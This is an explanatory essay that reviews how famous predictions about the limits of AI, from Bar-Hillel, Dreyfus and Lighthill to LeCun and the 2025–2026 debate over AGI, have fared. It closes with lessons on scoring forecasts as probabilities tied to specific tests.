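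A proper series of tests would keep the target, channel and test length the same for years, and would give every model the best instructions testers could find. Testers can no longer run some of the missing tests, because developers have withdrawn older models such as GPT-4.5. Judges who use chatbots every day may also learn to recognise them, so a machine's score could fall even if the machine stayed the same. Testers could correct for this by including the same old program, such as ELIZA, in every round.

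Unlike capability, imitation has a known perfect score, which is a total variation distance of zero. We don't know whether progress will stop before it gets there, and a plateau close to zero would be hard to detect. If machines got stuck at a distance of 0.04, the best judge would be right 52 per cent of the time. Measuring that rate to within two percentage points would take about 2,400 verdicts, roughly ten times the 254 games behind GPT-4.5's score.

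## How have earlier claims about the limit fared?

Forecasters who can't infer the limit from a failed test or a trend often turn to expert opinion. Since the 1950s, experts have made confident claims about what machines can and can't do, and many of those claims are now old enough to check.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, set out a method for assessing past claims about AI. They count any claim about future AI that could turn out to be false as a prediction, including a claim that something is impossible. For each prediction, they ask what exactly it rules out, what unstated assumptions it rests on, and how it would have looked to someone who didn't know what happened next. They use the original wording because people tend to misremember their failed predictions as successes.

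Some bold claims about the limits of AI rule out very little. Bruce Edmonds, for example, argued that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. That could be true even if a machine outperformed every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

### The box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, made one of the clearest early claims in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). He described a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work out that the pen in the story was a playpen.

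His reason was that readers use knowledge that isn't in the text. They know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, and giving a computer more of the surrounding words would not supply this knowledge. When colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked, Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He thought the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine do the same.

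Bar-Hillel forecast that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not arrive "in the foreseeable future", and that held for decades. But he was wrong that no imaginable program could tell which kind of pen John's box was in, because today's language models can. The example is famous and may have been in their training data, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind. Nobody had to write the encyclopedia for them, because they learned a great deal about boxes and pens from ordinary text.

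Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. In the same passage, he mentioned the view that the field was unlikely to escape its impasse without a radical change of approach. His claim would have been much more accurate if he had limited it to the approaches of the time.

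He also warned against what others had called the "80% fallacy". Researchers who have solved 80 per cent of a problem often expect the rest to take a quarter of the effort they have already spent, when it may take many times as much. The warning still applies to anyone who sees a machine pass a short imitation test and assumes that machines will soon pass a long one.

### "The boundary is near"

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) attacked the field more broadly in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He described a recurring pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties. He thought the difficulties arose because people process information in ways that digital computers cannot. People keep possibly relevant facts at the edge of their attention, tell essential features from inessential ones, and tolerate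 ambiguity.

One of his examples was betting on a horse race. The horse's age, jockey and past results usually matter most, but occasionally what decides the race is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program could never finish examining every such fact, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

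Dreyfus expected computers to make progress on simple, fully defined problems. He thought they could do little in complex games such as chess and go, and nothing in everyday activities such as understanding natural language, guessing riddles or recognising varied and distorted patterns. He concluded that "the boundary is near", which Armstrong and colleagues misquote more cautiously as "may be near". In his view, significant progress beyond it would need "computers of an entirely different sort", and the only example was the human brain.

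When Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", he was describing the programs of 1965, not making a forecast. In 1967 he lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt, in a game that *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* analyses. The loss embarrassed him but did not refute any of his predictions. But he had also argued that attempts to refine the rules chess programs use to evaluate positions would eventually run into a limit "of principle rather than simply of practice". The computer Deep Blue refuted that claim in 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using fast search and a set of such rules.

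The computer scientist Seymour Papert had already attacked this reasoning in the 1960s. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. Bar-Hillel's use of "imaginable" is open to the same objection.

Even so, Armstrong and colleagues call many of Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient", especially from an outsider who disagreed with nearly all the experts. He was right that programmers would struggle to capture everyday language in explicit rules, but wrong that the solution required a different kind of computer, because the neural networks that eventually succeeded run on digital machines. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wondered whether engineers could design a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague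 similarities". Neural networks fit that description fairly well, though they came mostly from advances in software rather than the new hardware Shannon was asking for.

In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus extended the argument to the practical skills that people acquire by having a body and living among others. This part is much harder to check, because no test of it is as clear as a game of chess.

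### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an independent view of AI research. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments from specialists. Lighthill blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion": the number of combinations a program may have to consider grows far faster than the number of facts it has. Twenty facts can form about a million groups, and 40 can form about a trillion. A method that works on a table-top world of coloured blocks may therefore be unworkable in the real world.

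Lighthill made several claims specific enough to check:

- He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach". By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.
- He reported that the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs, that the intelligence in them came from the people who wrote their rules, and that researchers did not consider learning programs applicable to chess "at present". In 2017 a program called AlphaZero learned to play far better than any human by playing against itself, starting with only the rules of the game.
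- He endorsed the general view that no one would develop a broad system able to learn from a large store of knowledge in the 20th century. Nobody did.

Lighthill refused to speculate beyond 2000, which helped his record. Some of the scientists who wrote to him in 1972 thought an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s and one exceeding human intelligence by 2000. He was much closer to the truth. The combinatorial explosion is also real, but it mainly hinders programs that search through explicit combinations. Networks that learn from examples avoid much of that search.

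Experts criticised Lighthill, as they had Dreyfus, for being an outsider. In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, McCarthy noted that Lighthill claimed no previous knowledge of the field and named many authors but cited no specific papers. Lighthill's report still damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade. This makes its accuracy harder to judge, because a forecast of slow progress may help cause slow progress by reducing funding.

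### Common sense in a sentence

In 2012 the computer scientist Hector Levesque and two colleagues turned puzzles like Bar-Hillel's into a systematic test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In one example, a program reads that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and must work out what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Because the two versions are nearly identical, a program can't do well just by noticing which words often appear together.

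Levesque and his colleagues claimed that a machine that passed their test would very probably be thinking in the full sense in which people think. They did not claim that no machine would ever pass. The best program in a 2016 contest scored 58 per cent, but by 2019 language models were scoring about 90 per cent. Two of the three designers later co-wrote a paper accepting that the models had defeated the challenge, but not that they had common sense. Their claim about what the test could show had failed. This hardly matters for output imitation, because a judge who asks about the trophy sees only the answer.

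In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an example of something he thought text could never teach. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves with it. LeCun said that he believed no text in the world explained this, and that even a hugely more powerful successor to the language models of the day would never learn it. Chatbots were answering the question correctly within about a year. (LeCun had led the research behind the networks that read handwritten cheques, so he had helped to refute one sceptic before becoming another.)

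His broader claim is still open. Later in 2022, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence. Many leading systems now learn from images as well as text, so their successes don't test this claim. He and Browning also didn't specify what score would count as coming close.

### Predictions of early success

Optimists have a poor record too. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made several predictions for the next ten years, which Dreyfus quoted in full. The table gives two of them, along with later predictions by Simon, his fellow pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Herbert Gelernter, who wrote a program that proved geometry theorems.

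| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer "will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer will discover and prove "an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | Missed |
| Gelernter, 1960: machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Missed |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do "any work a man can do" | 1985 | Missed |
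| Minsky, 1967: people will have largely solved the problem of creating AI | Within a generation | Missed, if a generation is about 30 years |

These people knew computers better than almost anyone. Armstrong and colleagues studied the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, and suggest why such experts went wrong. The organisers expected a well-chosen group to make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. Computers were already doing calculations that had required great skill from people, so it was reasonable to assume that tasks people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, would be easier still for a machine. Researchers discovered only later that such tasks are often harder for machines.

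Claims that a machine has already succeeded need checking as well. According to Dreyfus, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof that Ashby said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who announced it in about AD 300.

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33 per cent of its judges, after five-minute typed conversations, that it was human. This met the figure in Turing's forecast for 2000, though he had not intended that figure as a pass mark. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges could blame its odd replies on his age or his English. The announcement greatly overstated the result, because the program had passed a particular test with an unusually easy target.

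### Why both sides look so bad

The sceptics' claims held up best when they had a time limit. Bar-Hillel limited his to the "foreseeable future" and Lighthill limited his to the "20th century", and both claims were sound. When sceptics named a specific task and set no date, machines eventually did it. Each of them had found a real weakness in the methods of the time but gave too little weight to methods not yet invented.

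But this sample is small, and it is biased because people remember a claim when events make it look foolish. Suppose experts make 100 claims that machines will never do something, and 20 turn out to be wrong. If we remember all 20 but only one in ten of the other 80, we will recall 28 claims, of which 71 per cent were wrong, although only 20 per cent of the original 100 were. The 2014 study has the same weakness, since Armstrong and colleagues chose five of the most famous predictions for their detailed cases.

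The form of the claims distorts the record further. A claim that no machine will ever do something can be refuted by a machine that does it, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. Every such claim in the record is therefore wrong or undecided, unless someone has proved it, as Turing did for the halting problem. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that engineers will never match even a crow's general intelligence is undecided. By contrast, a prediction that machines will succeed within 20 years is wrong if they haven't succeeded by then, even if they succeed a year later.

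Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute searched for predictions about AI published from 1950 to 2012 and found 257, of which 95 said when AI would arrive. Armstrong and colleagues analysed the dates and found no sign that they were converging. More than a third of the predictions, from experts and non-experts alike, put AI 15 to 25 years away. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. Experts do best when they get quick feedback on their judgements, but people who forecast the arrival of human-level AI get almost none.

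Forecasters are also poor judges of their own success. Armstrong and colleagues split Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them, allowing two extra years for each to come true. The volunteers rated the statements "true" or "weakly true" 42 per cent of the time, which the researchers considered impressive for such specific predictions. A review that Kurzweil commissioned counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct.

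### The disagreement in 2025 and 2026

Experts still disagree about how far current methods can go. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as broadly capable as a person. In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

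Less than a year later, a comment in the journal *Nature* argued that machines had already reached human-level intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains that they use three levels of evidence:

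- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, problem solving at the level of a PhD in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

They consider that leading language models have reached the first two, and that general intelligence does not require the third.

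The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the shift from talking about general intelligence to AGI, and argues that the bigger problem is the question being asked. Other critics reply that people and language models are not comparable black boxes, because engineers designed the models and know the principle on which they work. This objection concerns process and minds, and does not show that the outputs differ.

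The AAAI survey and the *Nature* comment may not conflict, since people who use different standards for AGI can disagree about whether it exists while agreeing about what each system can do. The survey question also leaves unclear what counts as a new approach. If a system built in 2028 met everyone's standard for AGI, researchers could still argue over whether it was a scaled-up version of the approaches of 2025 or something new. Both claims are too vague to test a limit until someone specifies the tasks.

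The evidence in the comment also shows more about ability than about imitation, since very few people could win a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad. Only the Turing test result bears directly on imitation. The comment's opening passage, quoted in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), relies on GPT-4.5's 73 per cent in that test, which came from five-minute chats in which the model used a carefully chosen persona.

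Chen, Belkin and their co-authors make a good objection to sceptics who revise their hypotheses after each success and always predict failure just beyond what machines have achieved. Such a revision is sometimes justified, because a success can expose a flaw in the test, as it arguably did with the Winograd schemas. Sceptics are much easier to take seriously if they say in advance which result would change their minds.

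### What a forecaster can take from this

Forecasts stated as probabilities are easier to score than claims of "never" or "soon". In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records on other questions) about progress in AI. On average, the experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

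One surprising result does not prove that a forecast was bad, since events with a probability of 8.6 per cent happen about one time in 12. Several errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, although these questions covered only a few related abilities. If we score the forecasts as we score a language model's predictions, the experts' loss on the olympiad was about 2.5 nats and the superforecasters' about 3.8. Anyone who had called the result impossible would have an infinite loss. Forecasters should therefore give some probability to outcomes that seem out of reach, which Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus did not do.

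The same rule applies to optimists. Machines have overcome the famous obstacles, but that doesn't justify concluding that they will overcome every obstacle. The record supports spreading probability over several possibilities: that current methods will be enough, that they will work but cost too much, that progress will require a new idea, and that no machine will ever succeed. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish problems that need only hard work and resources from those that need insight, which is much harder to date. A forecaster who thinks a new idea is necessary should therefore give a wide range of dates, and shouldn't assume that a problem nobody yet knows how to solve will never be solved.

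These probabilities also have to refer to a specific test. Someone might reasonably give a 5 per cent chance that by 2050 no machine will have passed an hour-long test of typed conversation with expert judges, and a 50 per cent chance that none will have passed for Anna, in person, with her sister for a year. A single probability that "machines will never fully imitate people" would hide that difference, and nobody could say in 2050 whether it had been a good forecast.
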